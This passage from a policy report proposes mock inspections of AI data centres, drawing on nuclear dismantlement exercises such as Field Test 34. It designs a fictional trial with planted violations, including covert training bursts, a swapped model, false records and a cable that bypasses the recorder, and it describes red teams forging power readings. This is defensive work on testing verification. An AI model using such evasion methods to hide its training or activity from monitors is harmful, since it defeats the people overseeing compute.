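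The monitors did not expect to have to explain why they wanted certain checks, or why they accepted or rejected a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a mishandled check could lead to a false finding that they had broken the treaty. The monitors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling", and when the monitors refused to answer, the hosts began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

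In the terms used at King's College, the two sides lost trust, even though their countries had shared nuclear secrets for half a century. This loss of confidence had nothing to do with the warhead, and a written rule about who must justify which decisions might have prevented it. The Norwegian inspectors of 2010 also finished with little confidence, but because they had seen too little of the building. A single confidence score would not distinguish these cases.

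Organisers could get a more useful measure by asking inspectors for probabilities. If a team says 20 times that it is 90% sure of an answer, it should be right about 18 times. A team that is right only 14 times is overconfident, even if it worked well with its hosts. This test works only if the organisers know the correct answers.

### Field Test 34

The nuclear exercise closest to a scientific experiment took place in 1967. The United States had offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000, and to obtain the uranium by destroying weapons in front of inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department tested whether such a demonstration would convince inspectors and how many secrets it would reveal, as the agency's *Field Test FT-34* (1969) describes. Staff at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission,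 which owned the weapons plants, had doubted the value of a field test, according to the commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967).

The test ran from June to October at four working plants and took about 43 person-years of effort. The organisers mixed 40 real weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes and divided them into four identical batches of 18. Almost all of the 26 inspectors were serving military officers with some training or experience in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They received ten days of training, worked in teams of two or four, and did not watch the weapons being taken apart. For each object, they had to answer "real" unless they could give a reason to call it a fake.

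The organisers gave the teams four levels of access and recorded how many classified facts each level exposed. Afterwards, anonymous weapons experts scored how valuable the information would be to a foreign country.

| Access to the weapons | Real weapons accepted | Fakes detected | Classified items exposed, whole inspection | Experts' value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: outside only, with size and weight | 85% | 3% | 34 | 8.6 |
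| 2: also open access doors and Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 | 18.1 |
| 3: also cameras, neutron counters and gamma-ray spectrometers | 92% | 53% | 60 | 27.4 |
| 4: also X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 | 97.2 |

Over all the objects, the share of correct answers rose from 48% at the lowest level of access to 80% at the highest. Ten of the 18 objects in each batch were real, so an inspector who accepted everything would have scored 56%, more than the teams with the least access did. Those teams missed nearly every fake and also rejected some real weapons. The best team got 17 of 18 objects right and the worst got 7.

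The detection rates depend heavily on which fakes the organisers chose to build. They designed one, a modified practice bomb, to fail when inspectors looked through its access door or used a Geiger counter. They expected the gamma-ray spectrometer to expose an imitation artillery shell, and X-rays to expose a modified training bomb. They expected the fourth fake, made from a training warhead for the Hawk missile, to pass every check. If this had gone to plan, inspectors would have caught none of the fakes at the first level and 25%, 50% and 75% at the next three. The inspectors did slightly better than planned at the first three levels and worse with the X-rays. A government with years to prepare could probably make better fakes.

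The teams also learned from their first batch, and they inspected the second, which contained the same types of object, faster. Some of the improvement at higher levels may therefore have come from practice. The teams' 720 judgements covered only nine types of object, so they are weaker evidence than 720 separate tests would be.

After the field work, specialists from the weapons laboratories judged the same objects on paper, this time with the added information that inspectors would get from watching the whole disassembly. They judged every object correctly, although some were only 99% sure that the real weapons would explode with full force. The value score for this level of access was 445, more than four times the score with X-rays. The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real.

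The agency estimated that a specially designed plant would have reduced the number of exposed items from 34 to 1 at the lowest level of access, but only from 112 to 59 at the highest. Field Test 34 did not use an information barrier, so repeating it with one would show how much a barrier improves the trade-off between access and exposure.

### Cheating in the laboratory

The organisers also cheated when inspectors checked the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. Technicians swapped materials, altered scales and secretly adjusted instruments, in some cases to make uranium appear about 2% richer in the isotope used in weapons. They interfered with 187 laboratory operations, and the inspectors caught 7.

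Most of those successes came from equipment failures or mistakes by laboratory staff. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed part of an instrument the night before. A team of three professional scientists, who took more time and listed ways the host might cheat, caught none of the 12 cheating attempts.

The agency still considered a detection rate of 4% a substantial risk for the host. Repeated cheating raises the risk of getting caught. If each attempt had the same 3.7% chance of discovery, a host that cheated 20 times would have about a 53% chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.963^20). But the chance per attempt can fall as hosts correct their mistakes. In this test, the organisers repaired the faulty equipment and briefed the technicians more fully, and the cheating became more effective as the test went on.

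Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* emphasises the agency's remedy of giving inspectors complete control of the equipment and materials, preferably in their own laboratory. This is an argument against re-running data-centre workloads on machines that only the host controls.

Weighing the material was no more reliable. Inspectors compared the weight of the weapons that went in with the weight of everything that came out, and the largest discrepancy was 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms). That was only about 3% of a batch's total weight, but about 93% of the weight of the fissile material recovered from a batch. Inspectors checking chip-hour accounts could miss a prohibited job in the same way if it were small compared with the site's total.

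### What 20 out of 20 proves

A planted violation gives the organisers something they can count. Suppose they arrange 20 violations and the inspectors catch them all. If the true chance of missing a violation is *m*, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − *m*)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Inspectors who miss 14% of violations would still catch all 20 about one time in 20, so a perfect score puts the miss rate below 14% with 95% confidence. If the inspectors missed one of the 20, that limit would rise to about 22%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, they would have to catch 59 out of 59, and for 1%, 299 out of 299.

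The organisers also need sessions in which the host is honest, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by accusing the host every time. By the same formula, if 20 honest sessions produce no accusations, the false accusation rate could still be as high as 14%.

An exercise with frequent cheating can also make accusations look too reliable. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of honest hosts. If half the sessions contain a violation, 94% of their accusations will be correct. If one real inspection in 100 involves a violation, only 14% will be correct. Organisers should therefore publish separate rates for missed violations and false accusations instead of a single accuracy figure. They should also keep the number of violations secret from the inspectors.

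None of these calculations can account for a trick the organisers never thought of. Twenty copies of one trick also test much less than 20 different ones. Kimpson's power monitor caught all 188 of its scored training episodes, which would put the miss rate below 1.6%, but only for the kinds of hidden training in the experiment and for a host that did not adapt. A red team should choose some of the violations without telling the people who designed the checks.

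Planted violations are easier to repeat in a data centre than in a weapons plant. Software could start an undeclared training job at random times over several weeks and record whether the monitors noticed. Testing inspectors takes longer, because each test needs a new hiding place or a new team. An inspector who has found an extra rack behind a partition will look there next time.

### Testing for leaks

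A host's satisfaction is as weak a measure of an exercise's success as the inspectors' confidence. Torland was sure in 2009 that it had protected its secrets, but a host can leak secrets without realising it.

In Field Test 34, classification specialists attended every inspection and listed the classified items on view. Analysts later searched the inspectors' notes, sketches, photographs and X-ray plates for those items, and counted them even if the inspectors had not understood their importance. On average, the inspectors had recorded 56% of the classified items exposed to them. Teams with more access recorded a larger share, mainly because they had cameras.

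Some of the leaks would have been hard for an escort to foresee. Inspectors could work out the frequency of one weapon's radar by measuring an antenna on its surface. They deduced the dimensions of weapon cores from empty containers that were not classified on their own. One team collected a speck of radioactive material from a work area that staff had already cleaned, and laboratory analysis of it revealed classified information.

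The organisers did not try to hide secrets, so these numbers do not measure how well a careful host could protect them. The method would work just as well with shrouds and escorts in place, and would show whether they helped. Reviewers should also score leaks by value as well as count them, because when inspectors gained access to X-rays, the number of exposed items nearly doubled but their value score more than tripled.

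In a data-centre trial, people who know the company's secrets would need to check the inspectors' combined notes against its list of protected conclusions. Notes don't capture everything inspectors remember, so the organisers could also ask them, before and after the visit, to estimate something like the number of accelerators. A much better estimate afterwards would reveal a leak even if the inspectors had written nothing down.

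The company's staff may not be the best judges, because reporting many leaks would help justify tighter restrictions. Outsiders with security clearances could check their work. Britain's defence ministry, for example, obtained clearances for members of British Pugwash so that Anderson and colleagues could review the ministry's classified research on warhead verification.

### Performance and substance

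Even an exercise with excellent results may have little effect on weapons. In 2007, the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory". Plant asks whether it has become "merely a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament". By 2019 Britain had spent two decades on verification research and made it central to its diplomacy, but had reduced its arsenal without verification. The only nuclear arms control agreement it had joined was the treaty banning nuclear tests.

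Plant finds part of the explanation in domestic politics. In March 2007, more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against their own government's plan to keep nuclear weapons. Verification research gave party leaders some disarmament work to show the sceptics. Plant calls this explanation rather cynical and considers it incomplete, because the ministers involved seem to have found the choice genuinely difficult.

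The wider record supports the criticism. The Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected the American uranium proposals before Field Test 34 began, and no treaty has since required inspectors to follow warheads through dismantlement. The American-Russian New START treaty expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

But the absence of a treaty doesn't show that the exercises failed technically. Cliff and colleagues note that the 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow had elaborate verification rules, the 2002 treaty had none, and New START brought strict rules back in 2010. Politics drove these changes, since inspection methods were available throughout.

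Defenders of exercises say they reveal problems while mistakes still do little harm. The 2009 inspectors thought that people who work only in a laboratory can easily lose perspective. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drew a similar lesson from Field Test 34 and recommended another full rehearsal at the actual plant, with the actual types of weapon, before any foreign inspector arrived.

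Exercises also train people. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports "enormous value" in sharing knowledge, challenging assumptions and building skills among countries with and without nuclear weapons. In its review of the Partnership's first ten years, the European Leadership Network argues that no other initiative has brought together more technical experts and officials from both groups of countries to work on disarmament verification. The training is valuable even without a treaty, but people's skills will fade if governments don't keep using them.

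The Partnership's claim about feasibility should be treated with more caution. By the end of its first phase, in 2017, it had already concluded that multinational monitoring of warhead dismantlement "should be possible" while protecting secrets. It repeated this conclusion after holding its practical exercises, which may have supported the judgement but can't have been its original basis. The Partnership also accepts that more technical work is needed.

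It treats confidence as building up over many inspections without ever becoming absolute. That is reasonable if the checks fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each miss 30% of violations would together miss 9%. If both relied on the same faulty detector, they would still miss 30%, however many times the inspectors returned.

Outsiders can see whether an organiser publishes failures, even though they can't observe its motives. NuDiVe's organisers published the inspectors' refusal to confirm that no material had gone missing. The detailed results of Field Test 34, including the seven detections in 187 attempts, originally appeared in a secret report. AI companies will have their own reasons to advertise a successful inspection, so before a trial starts, the parties should agree to publish the number of planted violations, misses, false accusations and leaks, whatever the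 result. They can publish these numbers without describing the secrets.

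## A first trial inspection of a data centre, worked through

A search in early December 2026 found no published account of a mock inspection of an AI data centre. A government or company may have held one in private, as Britain and the United States did with their early nuclear exercises. The nearest public equivalent is Lucid Computing's testbed inside a government-funded research institute.

Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version that will monitor two servers with a total of 16 H100 accelerators while they do real work. The equipment should confirm where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute's red team will try to forge power readings, route traffic around the monitors and tamper with the servers, and Lucid won't see the test plan in advance.

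The project includes independent attackers and a promise to publish failures, which is more than most nuclear exercises had. But it tests equipment, without a visiting team that has to negotiate access with a nervous host. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. A 10% error is equivalent to less than two accelerators in the testbed, but 8,300 at a site like Meta's. Lucid describes plans for 18 months of work and gives no results yet. It says nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators.

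Researchers can also practise in a working data centre. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers them free access to a cabinet in one in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they learn. Lucid doesn't guarantee accelerators, but a team could still practise tracing cables and applying seals.

Enforcing American export controls could be another rehearsal. Avellar and Grunewald argue that checking where exported chips are would test methods a later AI agreement could use, and would be useful even if no such agreement followed.

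### What researchers have proposed

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield puts trial inspections last in a five-stage plan for an international AI agency. Government institutes would first test new models, work out common standards and try monitoring companies remotely. Inspectors would then visit the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

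That order makes sense for inspections with legal force. A rehearsal could come much earlier, while engineers can still change the monitoring equipment cheaply. Belfield also wants pilot projects to develop procedures that don't give away information, so the disagreement is small.

Harack and colleagues think near-term research and government policy can reduce the cost and security worries of later agreements. They consider gradual introduction and learning from experience good verification practices. They also assume, pessimistically, that companies will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, inspectors will have to visit small sites too, and a procedure tested on a few racks would be useful in its own right.

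Participants at a research event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026 discussed who should carry out inspections. They used a database of 99 verification arrangements from arms control agreements signed between 1959 and 2015. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that states inspected each other in 95% of the arrangements between two countries, while international institutions supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases in agreements with more parties. It concludes that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would monitor continuously and remotely, and send people when something looked wrong. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data but recommends that governments begin by overseeing AI companies directly, while preparing an international body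 for later.

The figures show what states chose, which is weak evidence about which inspectors did better. Even in the larger agreements, states inspected each other in slightly more than half of the arrangements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify pay as a problem. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This would matter more for a permanent inspectorate, which would have to keep its experts, than for a trial, which can borrow them for a few weeks.

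### Hadria inspects nothing, Inveria inspects Hadria

The plan below is an illustration written for this report, and its numbers are only starting points. Hadria, a fictional country, hosts inspectors from Inveria, another fictional country. A fictional treaty lets both countries use existing AI models but forbids them to train new ones. Hadria declares that four racks in one of its data centres, with 128 accelerators, run only inference on a single model. To keep the exercise simple, Hadria has no right to inspect Inveria in return.

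The organisers rent the racks in a working commercial hall, so that deliveries, repairs and other tenants get in the way as they would in a real inspection. They choose a section with a solid floor, its own electrical panel and its own network link. Renting the racks for two runs of six weeks each would use about 258,000 accelerator-hours and cost about $770,000, assuming $3 per accelerator-hour.

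The stand-in is Qwen3 4B, the small open model whose rounding Cankaya has already reproduced. Because it fits on one accelerator, the organisers can disconnect the network between the servers. The largest models are spread over many chips, so this trial would reveal little about monitoring the traffic between chips.

Hadria still needs something to protect, so the organisers give it 20 invented secrets. Ten minor ones, such as customers' names, are worth one point each. Eight are worth five points each, including the number of requests the model processes together. The last two are worth 25 points each: a training recipe stored on one of the servers, and a passphrase in the instructions the model receives before every conversation. Four of the 20 appear nowhere in writing, and an inspector could learn them only by combining harmless facts.

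Unlike real secrets, invented ones can be planted in different versions in different places, so the organisers can trace a leak. Suppose the rack labels call Hadria's next model "Heron" and the control-room screen calls it "Bittern". If an inspector later writes "Heron", the leak came from the labels. The organisers can also use new secrets for the second run and publish the old ones.

Each run involves 32 people: eight inspectors from Inveria, 12 hosts from Hadria and 12 organisers. Six of the hosts are escorts. Three of the organisers are controllers who can stop the exercise, four form a red team that carries out the violations, and five are evaluators. The escorts don't know when the red team is cheating, so they can't give it away by accident, as a technician did in Field Test 34. The second run needs eight new inspectors, because the first team will have learned the building's layout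 and the red team's methods. The organisers should recruit all 16 inspectors at once and divide them between the teams at random.

### Negotiation and the first visit

The teams negotiate for six weeks, mostly by video, starting from a ten-page draft. Before anyone travels, they have to agree on the list of conclusions Hadria wants to protect and on what happens after an alarm.

A failed check alone doesn't show whether the cause was error or malice. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing a system much like Cankaya's, therefore calls for increasingly thorough steps that end with a finding of one or the other.

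In this exercise, Hadria has two hours to explain an alarm. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the inspectors, they may re-run 50 more records and ask a technician to open one server. A joint group then has until noon the next day to reach a finding. The inspectors may also leave a case unresolved, because NuDiVe's inspectors had one they could neither clear nor call cheating.

The familiarisation visit lasts two days, with the inspectors entering the hall in two groups of four. The teams then have two weeks to revise the rules. The whole exercise takes place twice, and the organisers change only Hadria's instructions:

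| | Cooperative host | Security-first host |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | Sent a week ahead, with walls, doors and cable entries | None |
| Time in the hall, first visit | Two hours per group | 75 minutes per group |
| Questions | Technicians answer on the spot | Written answers the next day |
| Photographs | Hadria releases them the same day | Hadria releases them after two days |
| Daily access during monitoring | Two hours | 75 minutes |
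| Extra visits, two per run | One hour's notice | 24 hours' notice |

The security-first instructions draw on the 2010 British and Norwegian exercise. They are realistic, since a company that had lost a model to spies might well insist on them.

### Choosing the equipment

The teams spend one week installing and checking the instruments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* places its recorder on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. In a shared building, a recorder there could capture other tenants' traffic, so the exercise places it on the section's own link. Hadria supplies 12 optical splitters. The inspectors draw four at random for the laboratory and four to install, and an evaluator walks with the inspectors from the box to the rack.

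Each side also brings a small computer to re-run Hadria's records, and the two sets of results have to match. The section's panel gets a power meter, and the inspectors compare its readings with those from their own meter for a day. Seals and cameras cover the racks.

The inspectors clamp current probes like those in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* to the eight accelerators of one server. At the false-alarm rate in that experiment, the eight probes would raise about 22 false alarms a day. A probe alarm therefore leads only to extra re-runs for that server and is never enough on its own for an accusation.

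During the same week, the inspectors watch while the probes record ordinary work, including at night and under heavy load. The organisers also measure how many requests the racks normally answer, so they can later calculate how much the inspection slowed the racks down. All the requests come from public question sets, which keeps real customers' data out of the exercise.

The organisers should give the red team a replica of the monitoring system four weeks before monitoring starts. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that a host could practise on such a replica and use only the attacks that worked reliably. A red team without one would be a less capable opponent than a real government.

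### Twenty days of monitoring

Monitoring runs for four working weeks, and the racks are off and sealed at weekends. Ten of the 20 days have no violations, and the other ten have two each. The inspectors know that some days will have no violations, but not how many. The controllers draw the order at random and publish a hash of the schedule before the first day, so that nobody can rewrite it to suit the results.

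| Planted violation | Number | Evidence that should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training in short bursts between customers' requests | 4 | Current probes, power meter |
| Training beside inference on the same chips, using spare capacity | 4 | Current probes, speed of re-runs |
| A secretly altered model that answers in place of the declared one | 4 | Re-run of records |
| False records that exaggerate how long a permitted job took | 3 | Speed of re-runs |
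| A server swapped for a faster one | 2 | Seals, serial numbers, cameras |
| A cable that bypasses the recorder | 2 | Search of the section |
| Tampering with a seal or probe | 1 | Daily checks |

The second type is worth including because the current-probe experiment didn't fully cover it. The experiment's software recognised this kind of training in separate recordings, but all 188 episodes in the continuous test used short bursts. Most of the servers in the exercise also have no probes, so inspectors have to detect training on them through the meter or the re-runs.

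The first three types make up 12 of the violations. Six of these use at least 150 accelerator-hours, about 5% of what the section can supply in a day, and the other six use less than 30. The results should show roughly how small a violation has to be before inspectors miss it. The red team chooses the details of half of all the violations without telling the people who designed the checks.

On three of the honest days, the controllers arrange an innocent mishap, so that an inspection team that treats every oddity as cheating will do badly. The mishaps are a failed accelerator that a technician has to replace, a software update that changes the rounding, and a camera that goes blank for 20 minutes.

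Each morning the teams meet for half an hour. The inspectors then check seals and serial numbers, always in pairs, and select 300 of the previous day's records to re-run, which is enough to probably expose false records if they make up 1% of the total. By five o'clock they must call the previous day consistent with the declaration, inconsistent with it, or unresolved, and state the probability that a violation took place. To prevent teams from scoring with vague accusations, a violation counts as caught only if the inspectors name the right server or cable and give the time to within an hour, or the right day for a swap or a cable.

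### Report, review and scorecard

The inspectors write their report in three days, without knowing the answers. Hadria then checks it for secrets, which takes one day in the cooperative run and three in the other.

Next, the inspectors sit a test of 20 four-option multiple-choice questions, one for each secret. Someone who had learned nothing would get five right on average, and ten or more only about 1.4% of the time. Eight people who never visited the site take the same test, in case some answers are easy to guess. The evaluators also search the inspectors' notes, and count a secret as leaked if it appears there or if most of the team gets its question right.

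The controllers open the schedule only then. The two teams spend two days reviewing every miss and false alarm, and the organisers publish the results within 60 days, whatever they are. Each run takes about four months from the first meeting to this review, compared with the 18 months of preparation that Britain and the United States needed for their 2011 exercise.

The organisers have to set pass marks before they see any results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests that a verification system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Applying the stricter figure to lost work would allow about 614 accelerator-hours over the 20 days. Suppose the two runs ended like this (the results are invented):

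| Measure | Pass mark | Cooperative host | Security-first host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 20 | At least 16 | 17 | 12 |
| Honest days wrongly called inconsistent, of 10 | At most 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest days left unresolved, of 10 | At most 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Secrets leaked, of 100 points | At most 5 | 34 | 6 |
| Accelerator-hours lost, of 61,440 | At most 614 | 920 | 350 |

Both runs would fail. With the cooperative host, the inspectors caught enough violations, but they also learned one of the two most valuable secrets and created too much work for Hadria. The security-first host protected its secrets much better, but the inspectors missed eight violations, and on four days the host had followed the rules but couldn't prove it. Those four days should interest companies, since they show that strict secrecy can hurt a host that has done nothing wrong.

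A single combined score would hide all this. With separate figures, the organisers can look for the rule behind each failure. If the planted versions showed that the recipe leaked through a technician's answer, for example, Hadria could restrict conversation in the next trial but keep sending the floor plan.

The difference between the two teams' results might not come from the hosts' attitudes. If the teams were equally likely to catch each violation, and caught 29 of the 40 between them, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more about 16% of the time. One team may also have had better engineers. Two runs are enough to find faults in the procedure, but measuring the effect of a host's attitude would take several more.

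### Allied institutes

The easiest partners for a first trial are probably the government institutes that test AI models. In 2024, Belfield listed the European Union and ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, as members of their international network. The British and American institutes had already agreed to exchange staff and hold at least one joint test on a public model. One institute could host the trial in a public research cluster, and another could send the inspectors.

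Their staff know how to test a model, but may not know how to find a hidden cable or tell whether someone has opened a seal. Nuclear and chemical inspectors could provide those skills. The cluster's other users would have to accept visitors and interruptions. Allies have less reason to suspect each other of espionage, so a trial between them would be easier to arrange, but its result would be less persuasive to a rival. Belfield thinks an international agency without China is more likely, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese spying.

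### Companies and their new auditors

An American company could host a trial with the auditors it has promised to hire. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

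A company would have to widen its auditor's task to include entering a data centre, since checking whether a model behaves as intended doesn't require that. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for another contract may not want to report that 12 of 20 violations were caught. A government institute or a second company could reduce this problem by setting the violations and marking the answers.

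Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than the accord's wording. A cloud provider may have promised its customers that no outsider will approach their equipment or record their traffic. Many AI companies run their models in buildings that belong to someone else. The largest site in Epoch AI's ranking, for example, is the Anthropic-Amazon one at New Carlisle, and Amazon isn't among the six signatories. Anthropic probably couldn't invite an auditor there without Amazon's consent. Holding the first trial in a rented section with its own link and artificial requests avoids most of these difficulties, but a later trial in a production hall would face them.

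Companies could also inspect each other, since their engineers understand the machines best. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. They are unlikely to let each other into their data centres soon if they couldn't settle terms for testing models that anyone can use.

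### The United States and China

A trial between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would be the most valuable and the hardest to arrange. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to exchanging views but do not mention inspections.

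Suspicion is the main obstacle. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust and accusations of AI theft, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and security could disrupt the talks. Export controls might also prevent a Chinese team from buying the accelerators it needs to re-run records, and American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor as an export. Published information is generally exempt, which is another reason to use an open model and ordinary commercial servers.

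Rivals have accepted more intrusive inspections, though. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that under a 1987 treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans watched every truck that left the gate. A first trial could be similarly limited, with each side's inspectors monitoring only the doors, the power meter and the network link, and leaving the server racks to a later visit.

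In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries might develop verification methods that both trust, and say that finding workable arrangements will require more testing and involvement from governments and industry. The dialogue could start with a tabletop version of the Hadria exercise, then move to four rented racks in a third country.

An allied trial in a public research cluster looks like the best first step, because waiting for the United States and China would waste time. The organisers could invite observers from AI companies and from China, who could watch the teams work, read the published results and criticise the procedure before their own side had to rely on it. If the trial used a public model, the observers would have little to steal.

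### Before real weights could be present

The step from Qwen3 4B to a company's best model is very large. In an exercise, the penalty for leaking a passphrase is 25 points, but a company can't recover leaked weights. The protective equipment is also far from ready. Lucid cites an assessment by Amodo that work on physical security, audits, and securing the computers that re-run records is not on track. Red-teaming of the re-run method had not begun.

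The computers for re-running records would therefore have to survive attacks by several independent red teams and leak nothing above the lowest value in repeated trials. Engineers would also need to show that honest work passes the checks when a model is spread over many accelerators and the network between them is running. The Hadria exercise avoids both difficulties by using a single-chip model.

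The host's ordinary security would have to improve too. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights. According to Belfield, no company had reached the third level by 2024, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If someone stole the weights from a company below that level a month after an inspection, the company might blame the inspectors, who would find it hard to prove their innocence. Contracts would have to cover this case in advance, as well as who pays for a leak, which customers have consented, and where the inspectors may work afterwards.

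A company could take on the risk in stages, starting with a secret version of an open model and then using an old model of its own that it no longer sells, with its own staff as the first inspectors. It should keep readable copies of its current model only on machines that the inspectors' equipment can't reach and on the sealed computers that re-run the records. A company that isn't willing to run its old model on those sealed computers has no reason to risk its current one.
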